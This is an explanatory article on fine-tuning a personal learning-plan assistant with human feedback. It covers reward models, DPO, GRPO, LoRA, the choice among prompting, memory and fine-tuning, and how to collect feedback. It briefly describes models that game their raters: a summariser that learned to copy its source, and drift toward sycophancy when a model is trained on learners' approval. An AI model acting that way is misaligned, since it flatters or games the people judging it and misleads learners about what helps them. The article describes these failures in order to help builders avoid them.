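# Personal AI assistants fine-tuned with human feedback

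## What a fine-tuned personal assistant is and how feedback changes a model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, answered George W. Bush and then continued with stray dates and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

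Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model that changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most people have encountered the results in general chatbots, but the same techniques can produce an assistant for one kind of task. If the training signal is people's judgements of its output, the assistant learns to do that task in the way those people reward, which may not be the way they want or the way that would help them most.

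A learning-plan assistant is a narrow assistant that decides what a learner should study, in what order and at what pace. For example, an adult with five hours a week wants to learn statistics, and the assistant writes her a twelve-week plan. In week four she reports that she managed only two hours and got lost at sampling distributions, so the assistant revises the rest of the plan. No formula can determine whether either plan was good, and two experienced teachers might well order the topics differently, so builders of such an assistant turn to human judgement.

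### What "personalised" can mean

Calling this assistant personalised could mean three things. It could be tuned to a task, so that anyone who asks gets a week-by-week plan with realistic hours, whereas a general chatbot might write an essay on why statistics matters. It could suit a group, such as working adults, who need short sessions and some slack for bad weeks. Or its plan could fit this one woman, given what she already knows, what she got wrong last week and how she likes to work.

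*Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research by how finely a system adapts: to one user, to a persona (a type of user), or to the preferences of the general public. Adapting to one user is the most precise but requires enough data about that user. Adapting to a persona works better when there is little such data. The levels do not include tuning to a task, which is reasonable because an assistant can become excellent at writing learning plans without any information about the learner.

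The distinction matters because standard training methods pool many people's judgements into one set of weights. By themselves, these methods fit a model to a task or to whatever group the raters represent (a rater is anyone whose judgements supply the feedback). The assistant is tailored to the statistics learner only if it also conditions its output on a user profile, meaning stored information about her, or if someone trains it on her feedback in particular.

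### From example answers to a score

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For example, an experienced statistics tutor might write a plan for each of a few hundred imagined learners. Training then raises the probability of each token in those plans, given the request and the preceding tokens. This teaches the model format and the basic habits of the job. But, as Lambert points out, SFT works one token at a time and only gives the model answers to copy. Preference training compares whole responses, so it can also show the model which response was worse.

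Comparisons are also easier to collect than good examples or scores out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Preference data therefore record which of two or more outputs a person preferred. Suppose the statistics learner's request produces two plans. Plan A starts with a small data set and introduces probability when she needs it, while plan B spends the first six weeks on probability theory. If a rater reads both and picks A, then her request, the two plans and the rater's choice make up one record.

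A reward model turns a pile of such records into a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a given request and answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives plan A a score of 2.3 and plan B a score of 1.3, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. With a gap of 0 the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data. For plans A and B, this loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

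The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. A score of 2.3 therefore doesn't show that a plan is good, only that raters would probably choose it over a plan scored 1.3 for the same request. The formula also assumes that a single score for each plan underlies every rater's choices. If half the raters want theory first and the other half want data first, the best-fitting reward model scores the two versions equally, just as it would if no rater had a preference.

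### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective in the form

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

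Here x is a request, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π produces, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. If the tuned model is twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a particular plan, then with β at 0.1 the penalty for that plan is about 0.3, and a raw reward of 1.0 becomes 0.7. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on judgements of text like the starting model's. Its scores are unreliable for text that is very different, so without the penalty training can drift into incoherent writing that still scores well.

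Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the model that maximises the objective above has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned round, this expresses the reward through the model itself, as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the request. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the model directly, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one:

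loss = −log sigmoid( β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the implied preference is 50%. To reach the 73% of the worked example with β at 0.1, the first ratio has to grow to about 22,000 times the second. Because a learning plan is long, small changes to each token are enough to do this, such as raising the probability of each of 500 tokens in plan A by 1% and lowering that of each of 500 tokens in plan B by 1%. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, a much simpler method, did as well as conventional RLHF or better.

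Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reinforcement learning but removes a network. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that early RLHF projects used, needs a second network, roughly the size of the model, to estimate the reward the model can expect on a request. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a comparison among several sampled answers to the same request. GRPO scores each answer, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the adjusted scores are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the fourth answer more likely and the first two less likely, again with a KL penalty to limit drift.

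*DeepSeekMath* also reports that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a harder set. But when the researchers allowed many attempts at each problem and checked whether any was right, the tuned model did no better than the untuned one. Reinforcement learning seemed to have made correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model could solve. This result comes from one small model on mathematics and may not hold in general, but it suggests that fine-tuning on raters' judgements could have a similar limit. For example, if the starting model never produces a sensible sequence of statistics topics, raters cannot choose one.

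A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays fixed. It works with any of the objectives above because it changes which numbers are trained, not the loss. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze each weight matrix W and added the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in OpenAI's GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 4 adjusts about 98,000. On GPT-3 this cut the file for one tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred tuned versions would then take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared original model, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters this small make it conceivable to keep separate ones for nurses and for school leavers, or even for individual learners.

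### How the methods developed

Researchers first learned rewards from human comparisons in simulated robotics and Atari games. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to apply the idea to language. They had a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters continue passages from books. Paid raters chose the best of four continuations, which meant the most positive in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another. After the model was tuned on about 5,000 choices per task, raters preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. A model tuned on 20,000 choices did no better. The same raters had made the choices used for training, so these percentages show little more than that the model had fitted their taste. Judgments of sentiment also varied between people. When choosing among four continuations, the researchers agreed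 with one another about 60% of the time and with the paid raters 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

Summarising was harder, and its results are more useful to anyone who wants to train a planner. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that only 2.5% of the sentences in the model's summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries by people. Copying did keep the summaries accurate (29 of 30, compared with 6 of 30 from the untuned model). But the instructions told raters to penalise errors and didn't mention copying, and a rater could save time by approving whatever matched the source. Raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the trained model's summary, while the researchers thought the human-written summaries were better.

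In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a research programme on problems like this. Her example was GPT-3, which had absorbed a great deal about illness but by default imitated whatever internet text a prompt resembled instead of giving good health advice. Cotra wanted researchers to take such tasks, which have no automatic score, and use human feedback to get the best answers the model could give. As a test, she suggested having people who know less than the model train it, with no experts involved, and then checking whether the result matches what experts would have wanted.

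One commenter argued that feedback selects for what looks good to the person judging, who may not know enough to tell whether it is good. The commenter compared this to a business owner who relies on a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows roughly what they want and the lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of practice, the outcome is not as good as it would be if the owner were also an expert. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem and thought that a successful project would have to go beyond plain feedback. The opposite worry, in another reply, was that the task might be too easy, since one could simply fine-tune on a corpus of expert advice.

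The objection about raters also applies fairly strongly to learning plans. Someone who does not yet know statistics can tell whether a plan looks manageable and friendly, but she can't easily judge whether it will teach her statistics. A model trained on her approval may therefore drift towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they like to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. The tutor's corpus from the other reply would help here, but only to the extent that the tutor's plans are good.

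Cotra remarked at the time that human feedback did not yet seem very profitable, but that soon changed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined SFT, a reward model and PPO to build InstructGPT from GPT-3. They used about 13,000 requests for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, although Ouyang and colleagues stress that the model had learned the preferences of a particular set of contractors and researchers. ChatGPT then made RLHF famous. DPO followed in 2023 and GRPO in 2024, and by the end of that year DeepSeek was using GRPO on a general model too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that this stage brought the model closer to human preferences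 and raised its benchmark scores, most of all where example answers were scarce.

The practical half of Cotra's proposal, getting a model to apply what it has absorbed, has become routine product work. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a larger process that also includes SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. He sees preference training as the way to teach style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, but he calls its reward a proxy at best, which training can over-optimise. Where verifiable rewards apply, they avoid the rater's blind spots. For the statistics learner, a program can check that a plan fits into five hours a week, but it can't check, on the day the assistant writes the plan, whether she will understand sampling distributions at the end of it.

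## Choosing between prompting, memory and fine-tuning

A builder can get a learning plan from an existing model without training anything. Prompting means writing better instructions. With memory or retrieval, software looks up stored facts and adds them to the request. Both approaches change only the text the model reads, not its weights, so they are quick to try and easy to undo. Fine-tuning is therefore justified only for problems they fail to fix.

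### Instructions alone

The *Personalized Learning Plan Generator* is a set of text files for Claude, Anthropic's language model. One file holds the general instructions and another an example plan. The learner fills in the rest with how she likes to study, what she wants to learn and what she already knows. The creator's profile specifies about an hour a day, one prescribed path and theory before practice. It also describes a course the creator disliked so that Claude will avoid similar ones. Claude breaks the objective into concept areas, which the learner can edit. It then looks for material, orders it by prerequisites and leaves out what she already knows. If only units 3, 6 and 8 of an online course serve her objective, the plan can assign just those.

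This took some careful writing and one example plan. The creator expects the files to work with other models, but gives no results on whether the plans are good or whether anyone learned from them. User testing showed that the many steps overwhelmed most people, so the creator now recommends a version that gathers the same information by asking questions. The creator also points out that a beginner doesn't know enough to see which topics depend on which. Having Claude order the topics gets her started, but she still can't tell whether the order is right.

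There is more evidence on GoalPlanMentor, a prompted system. *Towards a large-language-model-based chatbot system to automatically monitor student goal setting* (Hew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 25 students on an eight-week education course. GPT-4 extracted each student's goal and plan from their chat history, while GPT-3.5 held the conversations. The extraction prompt contained a role, a list of steps, an output format and one worked example. In the example, a student discusses the objectives of a make-up course for a fictional character, and the correct output is that the student has stated no goal of their own.

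Two human coders checked the extractions in week 4 and judged the goals fully correct for 20 of the 25 students and the plans fully correct for 17. One student had never discussed a plan, but the system produced one anyway. Over three weeks, the average accuracy stayed between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5, which is fairly good for a system with no training data.

It is much less clear whether it helped the students. The 20 who answered a questionnaire rated its usefulness at 3.40 out of 5 for setting goals and 3.35 for planning. Hew and colleagues called these ratings significantly above the midpoint, but they used 2.5 as the midpoint, and the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. Against 3, the t statistics drop from about 4.3 and 4.1 to 1.9 and 1.7, below the 2.09 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with 20 answers. The five students who found the goal-setting most useful also averaged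 51.0 on the final assignment, against 31.8 for the five who found it least useful. There was no control group, so this could just mean that stronger students got more out of the system.

### Memory that the model reads

In interviews, 13 of GoalPlanMentor's students asked for feedback tied to the course content. The model didn't have that content, so the natural fix is to supply it.

A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so GoalPlanMentor stored students' chats in one database and their weekly goals and plans in another. At the start of a session, the software checked the previous two weeks for a goal. If it found one, the chatbot asked the student to recall it, showed her the stored version and offered to change it. Twelve students valued these reminders, and one said she sometimes forgot her objectives while taking in new material. Consumer chatbots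 such as ChatGPT also offer memory features, which carry facts about a user into later conversations.

An entry in the statistics learner's record might read "managed two hours in week four; lost at sampling distributions". Once the record is too long to include in full, the software has to search it and add only the relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval. A wrong entry or a poor search can lead to a wrong plan, however good the model is.

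Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a researcher in AI alignment, built a larger system of this kind from his own journals. *Making of IAN v2* (Kirchner, 2025) describes how he had Claude Sonnet 4 search his notes and write a page on each of his most frequent topics. He told it to separate observations from inferences and to link every observation to its source, which he says mostly solved the problem of invented facts. He then ran Claude Code, an agent that can search and edit files, inside the folder of notes.

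When Kirchner spots an error, he writes a correction in his journal. Claude then proposes changes to the affected pages, and he accepts or rejects each one. He accepts more than 95%, though that figure depends on how closely he reads them. Like a rater, he is judging a model's output, but his decisions change a document and not the model's weights, and he can see exactly what each one did.

### Fine-tuning for one job

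Kirchner had tried fine-tuning first. As he describes in *Making of #IAN*, in 2021 he collected about 50 megabytes of his emails, chat messages and notes and tuned GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to continue text as he would. The tuned model reflected his interests and produced ideas for tattoos and poems that he enjoyed, but it was a poor assistant. When he asked for the capital of Spain, it responded with a string of further questions. When he rephrased the question as a sentence to complete, the model first produced Seville, then Madrid on the second try. It also needed specialised hardware running all the time, which became too expensive when a research grant from Google ran out.

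Kirchner considers the second system better in every way that matters. The comparison is uneven, because the second system also had a much stronger model, four years newer. The first learned to imitate everything he had written, including lunch plans, with no indication of which text was useful. His experience is a good reason not to tune on raw personal notes, but it is much weaker evidence about tuning on examples that someone has judged.

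In *Fine Tuning an LLM to Grade Language Learning Prompts*, Rick Carlino started with a GPT-4 prompt that graded his answers to Korean exercises. He reviewed the collected data by hand and tuned GPT-3.5 on about 1,200 examples for $1.41. The tuned model needed far fewer hints in its prompt, so it cost about a hundredth as much to run. It was more lenient about small grammatical errors, which GPT-4 often rejected, and Carlino thought correcting this would take labels from native speakers. Many of his exercises were in the training set, so he suspected quality might fall as he added new ones.

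He later added a note that the work wasn't worth doing in 2025 because general models had become better and cheaper. He wrote that it might still be worthwhile at scale, but that he doesn't operate at scale.

PlanLLM is closer to a learning-plan assistant, since it guides a user through a sequence of steps and has to bring her back when she strays from them. Glória-Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2024) built it for cooking and describe it in *Plan-Grounded Large Language Models for Dual Goal Conversational Settings*. They generated 10,000 dialogues from 1,000 recipes, using 3,600 real interactions to model what users tend to ask next. They then trained Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using SFT followed by DPO.

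Software made each rejected answer in PlanLLM's preference data by a rule, such as picking the wrong recipe step or a fact about a different dish, and no person compared the answers. A builder could do the same for learning plans by swapping two topics so that sampling distributions come before probability. This takes little work, but it only covers mistakes the builder has already thought of.

With GPT-4 as the judge, PlanLLM responded correctly to 89.5% of clear requests such as "next" but to only 48% of ambiguous ones such as "I am finished". In one of the paper's sample dialogues, it wrongly described basil pesto as mainly crushed garlic bread and basil. Five participants rated whole conversations from 0 to 2, and PlanLLM averaged 0.80 on a normalised scale, against 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model. For each type of task, that is 8 points out of 10 against 7, so one participant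 changing one rating by one point would erase the difference. Some participants noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo invented steps or stopped going one step at a time. Tuning ought to reduce such lapses, but the comparison is with a model from 2023.

The clearest successes come from companies with very large volumes of similar requests. OpenAI reported that Indeed, a job-matching site, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations and cut the tokens in each prompt by 80%. Indeed then went from under a million messages a month to about 20 million. OpenEvidence, a health-care company, now makes billions of calls a week to tuned models and has cut response times by more than half and costs by 44%, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. These figures are about speed and price and don't show that the tuned models give better answers. Activant is also repeating claims from a company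 that sells the hosting.

### How the options compare

| | Prompting | Memory or retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Instructions, perhaps one example | Facts about each user or the course | 1,200 examples for Carlino, 10,000 generated dialogues for PlanLLM |
| Main costs | A longer prompt on every request | Storage and search, plus a longer prompt | Collecting judgements, training and often hosting |
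| Correcting an error | Edit a sentence | Edit or delete an entry | Add examples, train and test again |
| Consistency | Depends on the model and the wording | Same facts each time, if the search finds them | Best on requests like the training data |
| Moving to a new base model | Reuse the text and test it | Reuse the records and test them | Train again |
| Privacy | The model's provider receives the prompt | The deployer holds a readable record | Weights may contain details that nobody can list |

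In terms of output quality, consistency is probably the best argument for fine-tuning. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who writes fictional characters says that prompting and retrieval weren't enough to keep a personality stable. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible, since a model can drift from its instructions in a long conversation, while a habit trained into the weights doesn't depend on an instruction. A learning-plan assistant needs stable standards more than a stable personality. If it cuts the workload for one learner who falls behind but scolds another, a deployer might reasonably want to use fine-tuning to correct the inconsistency.

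Preference tuning can also bring a cheaper model up to the level of an expensive one. Crawford (2026), in *Open-Source AI Judges Beat GPT-5.2*, reports a test by Together AI, which sells tuning and hosting. The company trained an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, on 5,400 preference pairs to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The tuned model was right 62.63% of the time, compared with 61.62% for GPT-5.2. One percentage point is little reason to switch, but the open model cost a fifteenth as much per token. The task was judging text, which is easier to score than writing a plan.

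The value of such a saving depends on volume. Suppose each revision of a learning plan needs 5,000 tokens of instructions and records and produces 1,000 tokens. At the GPT-5.2 prices Crawford gives ($1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens), one revision costs about 2.3 cents, and weekly revisions for a thousand learners cost about $100 a month. A tuned open model may need its own rented processor, which costs $3.99 an hour, or about $2,900 a month, according to Wyse's *Together AI*, a price listing from April 2026. On these figures, renting the processor is cheaper only above roughly 29,000 learners. The threshold is much lower with providers that host tuned models and charge by the token.

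Portability is easy to overlook until the base model is withdrawn. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, along with every tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. A deployer that relied on prompts and records can move both to the recommended replacement and test them there. A deployer with a tuned model has to train another one, if the replacement can be tuned at all. The preference data outlast the model, so it makes sense to treat them as the lasting asset and plan to rebuild the tuned model every year or two.

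### Deleting what an assistant has learned

Suppose the statistics learner mentions her panic attacks before exams and later wants the assistant to forget this. If the fact is stored in her user profile, the deployer can delete the entry so that the model never reads it again.

Even deleting a stored fact takes some care, because systems copy information. GoalPlanMentor extracts goals from stored chats, so deleting a goal but keeping the chat would leave the source in place. Kirchner's topic pages summarise his journal, so a page could still contain a fact after he had deleted the original note. But a person can search all of these places and check that the fact is gone.

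Fine-tuning, by contrast, spreads a fact across many weights. Each training example shifts many of them slightly, by amounts that depend on all the earlier examples. The model contains no separate record of one learner's contribution, so nobody can subtract it afterwards. The dependable remedy is to go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train again without her data.

Retraining a small assistant without one learner's data may be inexpensive. If the preference data consist of 2,000 comparisons of about 2,500 tokens each, one pass through them is 5 million tokens, or about $20 at $3.99 per million. The deployer needs to have recorded which examples came from which learner, and has to test the new model before releasing it. Removal is simpler if a LoRA adapter was trained on that learner's data alone, because the original model never changed and deleting the adapter file removes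 everything it learned. Deleting an adapter trained on a thousand learners' data would also remove what it learned from the others.

The form of the training data also affects what a model is likely to repeat. Kirchner trained GPT-J to reproduce all of his text, including private messages. In DPO, the loss covers the two answers and treats the request as given, so if the learner mentions panic attacks in her request, training doesn't directly teach the model to write those words. But if the preferred plan says "because of your panic attacks, we will skip the mock exam", training raises the probability of that sentence. Removing such details from the plans before training therefore helps, although information about her might still be inferred from the weights.

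It is hard to judge from these projects how much a tuned model remembers. Kirchner noticed that his 2021 model often described real people doing things they might well have done, but never recounted an event that had actually happened. He still suspected that a careful analyst could separate true statements from plausible inventions, so he didn't release the weights. This was an informal observation of one small model in ordinary use, and he reports no systematic attempt to extract his messages, so it doesn't establish that the model wouldn't leak them. A deployer who can't test for leaks should assume that they are possible and keep personal facts out of the weights. Deletion can also be a legal duty, which is another reason to keep such facts where someone can find and delete them.

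Prompting and memory don't keep data private either, because they send the learner's record to the model's provider with each request. Kirchner says he is comfortable sharing his journals with Claude because he knows how AI companies work, but that most people would understandably be warier. He had also been tempted by commercial tuning services, but didn't know which company to trust with his data.

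### What a builder can buy in late 2026

OpenAI has mostly left the fine-tuning market. In a 2025 report for businesses, quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a suit off the rack and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. On 7 May 2026 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it cut off those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs. A GPT-4.1 model tuned on that last day would normally be usable for only eight days. Tessl attributes the withdrawal to the best general models having reduced the need for fine-tuning, which fits Carlino's experience.

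OpenAI's guide to DPO recommends that customers who still have access start with SFT on the preferred answers. Each DPO example can contain only one turn of conversation, so the method is better suited to writing a first learning plan than to the long exchange in which a learner and an assistant revise it. OpenAI tests each tuned model for 13 categories of harmful output and blocks models that fail too often.

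Other large providers offer limited fine-tuning. A mid-2026 comparison by Kensink Labs lists supervised and preference tuning for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and puts the price of using a tuned model at one and a half times the normal rate. For Claude, it lists only supervised tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, through Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft kept GPT-4o tuning open longer than OpenAI did, but only for customers who had started by 31 March 2026, and it retires their tuned models a year after that date.

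A new builder will therefore probably use an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. ModelBrew, a small vendor, charges $3.99 per million training tokens for SFT or DPO on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Together AI also offers DPO, and CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* lists its lowest supervised rate, for LoRA on small models, as $0.48 per million. Kensink Labs lists supervised tuning of GPT-4.1 at $25 per million, and OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists reinforcement learning at $100 an hour. These prices change often, but token rates are unlikely to determine the choice at this scale, because paying people to compare 2,000 pairs of learning plans would cost far more than training on their answers.

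Open weights also reduce the risk to a deployer if a tuning service shuts down. Tinker, a tuning service from Thinking Machines, lets customers download their tuned weights, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. The deployer can then keep running them on another host if the service closes, although the base model will still fall behind newer ones.

### A procedure for the learning-plan assistant

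It makes sense for most builders to start with the option that is easiest to reverse and move on only when they can name a failure it doesn't fix.

1. **Write the prompt and test it.** The builder writes instructions, adds one good example plan and runs perhaps 50 realistic requests through the best model the budget allows. An experienced tutor reads the plans and describes each fault in a sentence. "Too many hours in week three" is more useful here than a score.

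2. **Sort the faults by cause.** If the plan ignores that the learner has already studied probability, the model lacked a fact, and the fact belongs in her user profile. If it recommends a chapter that isn't in the course, the system needs to retrieve the syllabus. If the hours don't add up, ordinary software can check them and send the plan back.

3. **Look at what is left.** Some faults persist even though the instruction is clear and the facts are in the prompt. The assistant might respond to every missed week by squeezing the lost work into the next one, when good tutors would sometimes drop a topic and sometimes extend the plan. Tutors may recognise the better revision without being able to write a rule for it, and this is where preference data are worth collecting. Pxplore, a research system that plans learning paths, did gain from training over prompting alone.

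4. **Check that the tutors agree.** If two tutors often choose different revisions for the same learner, a tuned model will learn a blend that may suit neither. Where the disagreement comes from learners' own preferences, a setting in the profile or a method that adapts to each user is a better answer than one set of weights for everyone.

5. **Tune on the skill and keep the facts outside.** The builder removes names and health details from the comparisons, trains a LoRA adapter on an open model and still supplies each learner's record through the prompt. The tuned model should then face the best prompted model on requests that neither the training data nor the prompt contains.

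6. **Repeat the comparison when a better base model appears.** The builder keeps the comparisons, the test requests and the plain prompt. If a newer model with the prompt alone matches the tuned one, the builder can retire the adapter, unless it is saving enough money to justify the upkeep.

A school with a few hundred learners would probably stop after the second step, but a company with a hundred thousand might fine-tune to cut costs, even if the plans were no better.

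## Collecting the feedback

Anyone tuning an assistant has to decide who judges its plans, what the judges see, which questions they answer, and when. Training can't recover information that these choices leave out.

### Who judges, and what they see

The learner knows whether five hours of study a week is realistic and whether a plan puts her off. A teacher is better at judging the order of topics but has to guess what the learner's week is like. Paid contractors are easier to find in large numbers but may know neither the subject nor the learner. Another language model can also judge the plans, at much lower cost.

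Learners and teachers seem to judge differently. *LearnLM* (Google, 2024) describes a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro tuned for tutoring. In one test, 18 medical students held 290 conversations with LearnLM and the original Gemini, and nine physician educators reviewed the transcripts. The students had no decisive preference, but leaned most towards LearnLM when rating which tutor was more enjoyable (by 9.9% on the rating scale). The educators preferred LearnLM on all five of their questions, including which tutor taught better (by 6.1%).

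A larger test on school and university subjects produced a similar split, although teaching experts played the learners. They had no substantial preference between LearnLM and Gemini, while the experts who read the transcripts preferred LearnLM by 13%. Part of the difference may be statistical, because each pair of conversations had one participant but about three readers, so the readers' average is more precise. Still, it probably makes sense to ask learners about workload and tone, and teachers about content and order.

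Raters also need enough context. A contractor who compares two plans without knowing how many hours the learner has or what they already know can judge little except the writing. The LearnLM team gave reviewers in its tests the learner's goal and the tutor's instructions. It also randomised which tutor came first and hid the tutors' names from participants.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters often judge longer answers to be more helpful and prefer fluent answers even when those answers are wrong. A plan with a paragraph under each week can look more thorough than a table of the same topics. The builder can reduce both effects by giving the two plans the same layout and a similar length, and by checking beforehand that every recommended chapter exists.

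### What the question asks

Suppose the statistics learner, who still doesn't understand sampling distributions, has to choose between two revisions of her plan. One moves on to regression with data from her job, and the other spends two more weeks on sampling distributions with short exercises. If asked "Which plan do you prefer?", she might choose regression, but if asked "Which would you complete?", she might choose the short exercises. If asked "Which would teach you more?", she might choose regression again, though her tutor would disagree because she can't yet follow the standard errors in it.

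All of these answers could be honest, but training on each would produce a different assistant. To answer the question about completion, the user has to predict what she will do, and the builder can later compare her prediction with what she did. She doesn't know enough to answer the question about learning, so a tutor should judge what she learned or, preferably, a test at the end should measure it.

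Small changes in how a question is asked can also change people's answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on surveys and decisions. People sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score when rating both on a numerical scale. They also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

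Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for similar effects in a data set where people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The requests were reworded but the question about them was not, so the result doesn't show how much a learner's answers would change if the question used "complete" instead of "prefer".

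A builder can measure how the question affects people's feedback by asking randomly chosen groups different questions about the same plans. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses this design, with one neutral question and two that steer people towards particular ways of judging.

It also helps to avoid words like "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Checking each rater's consistency won't reveal the problem, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. The builder has to ask raters what they meant.

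Schools and education companies told Google's LearnLM team that good tutoring varies too much by age, subject and culture to fit one definition. The team therefore began each conversation in its preference data with a different system instruction, which is text that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Each instruction described how to teach, and raters judged each of the model's turns by how well it followed the instruction. The team used these ratings to train a reward model for RLHF.

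The team reports that SFT improved instruction-following somewhat and that reinforcement learning was significantly more effective, because the raters' judgements captured subtle differences over long conversations. It doesn't say how many raters supplied these judgements or whether they were teachers.

For learning plans, an instruction might be "If the learner misses a week, cut the least important topic before adding hours". Raters can then judge which revised plan follows the instruction better, and different schools can set different instructions. But whoever writes the instruction decides what counts as good teaching, and a plan that follows a bad instruction will get a high rating.

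### When to ask

The learner can only judge how a plan looks on the day she receives it. After a week she knows how heavy the workload is, and after twelve weeks she can take a test. Later feedback is more informative, but learners who have given up are less likely to provide it, so a survey at the end will mostly reach those whose plans suited them.

An assistant can also ask before it acts or wait for a correction. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using simulated users. The assistant kept written notes on each user's preferences and asked only when the request was ambiguous and the notes didn't settle it.

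In simulated household tasks, an assistant that could only ask questions beforehand later made the right choice 54.1% of the time. One that learned only from corrections reached 67.9%, and one that used both reached 70.5%. After the users' preferences changed and the assistants had another period to learn, the assistant that could only ask fell to 35.7%, while the other two scored 68.3% and 68.8%. It had stopped asking because its outdated notes seemed to contain every answer.

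Real learners will probably answer less reliably than simulated ones, and may get tired of answering. Notes could still become outdated, so a learning-plan assistant should ask about available hours before it writes the first plan, accept corrections afterwards and occasionally check that old notes are still true.

### Choices, clicks, edits and later behaviour

| Form of feedback | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
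|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two plans a person favours | Both plans may be bad |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether someone liked or disliked a plan enough to click | Most users may never click, and one click covers the whole plan |
| Edit | Where the plan failed and what should replace it | The parts she left alone may be unread, not approved |
| Written comment | The reason for a judgement | The stated reason may be vague or wrong |
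| Later behaviour | What the learner did with the plan | Her job or health may explain it better than the plan does |

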